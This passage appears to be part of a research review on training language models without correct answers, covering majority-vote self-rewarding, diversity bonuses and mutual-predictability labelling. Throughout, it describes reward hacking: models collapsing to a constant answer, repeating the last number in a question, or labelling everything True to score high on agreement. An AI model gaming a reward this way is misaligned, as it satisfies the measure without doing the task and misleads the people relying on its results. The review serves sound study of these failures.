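Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. Setting aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, was enough to find a good stopping point. Like the trusted grades in peer prediction, these problems provide a little outside information about which answers are correct.

The second was to record the original model's majority answers once and train on those. This kept training stable and worked about as well as updating the answers along the way. A constant answer no longer earns the full reward because the recorded answers differ between problems. However, the model is still rewarded for repeating any mistakes in the recorded answers.

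The third approach was to train only on the easiest one-third of the problems. They could pick these without any correct answers by choosing the problems on which the model's solutions agreed most. Accuracy kept improving over three passes through the data and came close to the accuracy from training on all of DAPO with correct answers. In Ding's terms, the model was more confident about these problems from the start, and there were fewer of them.

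The multi-task rule from peer prediction suggests another remedy, subtracting from the reward the rate at which answers to different questions match. A model that answered 12 to everything would then earn nothing. But a model that always repeated the last number in the question would earn close to the maximum, because its samples for each question would always match and its answers to different questions rarely would.

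Ding tested a related bonus for spreading answers evenly over each batch of questions. A large enough bonus stopped the small Transformer from favouring one answer. But another direction shared by the questions then became unstable, and the answers still settled into a pattern unrelated to the task.

*Co-rewarding* also compares a model's answers to differently worded versions of a question, or takes the target answers from a slowly updated copy of the model. Rewording should discourage answers that depend on accidental wording, but it can't rule out a constant answer, since a model that answers 12 to every question will also answer 12 to every paraphrase. The slow copy works more like the recorded answers, because the target can't immediately follow the model towards a constant answer.

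A newer method, TTRL-Guard, checks for signs that correct answers are disappearing from the samples and intervenes before a wrong majority answer dominates them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey that describes the method, cautions that agreement still does not independently guarantee that an answer is correct.

Hwang and Hwang studied how large a bonus for rare answers has to be. In a group of G samples, an answer that appears k times earns a bonus of −c log(k/G), where c is the strength of the bonus. Suppose all samples but one give the majority answer. Each of those earns 1 plus a very small bonus, and the odd one out earns only its bonus, c log G. The odd one comes out ahead if

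c > 1 / log(G − 1)

With eight samples, c has to be above 0.51 if the designer adds the bonus to the reward before the training algorithm rescales it. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, rescales rewards by dividing them by their standard deviation within each group. If the designer adds the bonus after this step, the bonus has to be about two to three times as large.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. A problem counted as collapsed when one answer made up at least 95% of its samples, though different problems could still have different answers. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems that started out undecided collapsed within 200 steps. When the bonus was added before the rescaling, with c = 0.6, at most 2% did. Adding the same bonus after the rescaling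 had almost no effect.

With the bonus, more problems had at least one correct answer among 32 samples (71%, compared with 56% without it), but a single sample was less likely to be correct (36.5%, compared with 48%). Before training, a single sample was correct 35% of the time.

A model that keeps many candidates is most useful if something else can pick out the right one. When a separate model trained to judge reasoning chose among 32 samples, it picked a correct one 53% of the time after training without the bonus, 57% after training with it, and 60% when the samples came from the untrained model. On these problems, training for agreement reduced the value of having many samples, and the bonus recovered only part of the loss.

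Hwang and Hwang also prove that, for a single question considered by itself, training with a bonus that treats all answers alike never changes the answers' order of probability. Such a bonus can keep a correct minority answer available, but it can't make that answer the majority.

He and colleagues suggest rewards that come from outside the model's own preferences, such as checking solutions on problems where checking is much easier than solving. In their preliminary experiments with these rewards, the model kept improving without the usual collapse. They also consider rewarding agreement useful on small, specialised sets of problems, where it didn't cause collapse even when all the initial majority answers were wrong.

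### Labels that predict each other

A language model can also label a whole data set so that the labels agree with each other. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use this to bring out concepts that a model has already learned from its training text, such as whether a claim is true. Their measure, mutual predictability, is the sum over all examples of

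log P(label of this example | all the other examples and their labels)

where the probabilities come from the pretrained model. The sum is high if the labels seem to follow a single rule that the model can recognise from examples. Unfortunately, "label everything True" is a very easy rule to recognise.

Wen and colleagues therefore also count logical contradictions. If response A is better than response B, then B can't be better than A. The full score is

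score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

with α usually set to 50.

The penalty alone may be too weak to rule out constant labels. Suppose there are 50 pairs of responses, each listed in both orders, which makes 100 labels. If the model can predict each sensible label with probability 0.95, those labels score 50 × 100 × log 0.95, or about −256. If it can predict a constant label with probability 0.99, constant labels score about −50 before the penalty. They contradict each other in all 50 pairs, and the formula counts each contradiction twice, so their total is about −150, which is still higher than the score for the sensible labels.

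Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score left many contradictions, so their search also repairs contradictions directly. It starts with about eight randomly labelled examples and adds others one at a time. Whenever two labels conflict, it compares the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the highest score. It can also revise earlier labels, and accuracy fell only moderately even when all the initial labels were wrong.

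The researchers then trained Llama 3 models on the resulting labels. The table compares the accuracy of these models, models trained on supplied labels, and CCS, an earlier method that searches a model's internal activations using logical consistency alone.

| Task | Supplied labels | Mutual predictability | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 78% | 77% | 67% |
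| Is this claim true? | 92% | 91% | 63% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68% | 53% |

The supplied labels were the correct answers for the first two tasks and one person's judgement for the third. On another task, guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, the method and training on correct labels both reached 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for people.

Without the guard against constant labels, the search almost always gave every example the same label when comparing responses, but rarely did so when judging claims. For claims and mathematics solutions, the rule was that two different answers can't both be true. Taken literally, this rule would allow the label "False" for everything, so other parts of the method must have prevented that.

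Logical consistency does even less to prevent shortcuts. A model could apply the rule "the longer response is better" without contradicting itself, and could easily recognise that rule from examples. CCS probably scored lower because many features satisfy simple logical rules. Mutual predictability narrows the choice to rules that the pretrained model readily infers from the examples and the task description. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, showing that such methods succeed when the pretrained model already approximates the process that generated the data well.

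Wen and colleagues showed the method's limit with pairs of poems. They counted the poem that mentioned the sun as the better one, but asked the model only which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's judgments of quality had nothing to do with whether a poem mentioned the sun.

Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The model labelled 5,000 pairs of responses by which was more helpful, harmless and honest, and these labels trained a second model that supplied rewards. The assistant scored as well on average as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and programming. They still want people to check how the model has interpreted the instructions, because labels can be perfectly consistent with each other and follow the wrong rule.
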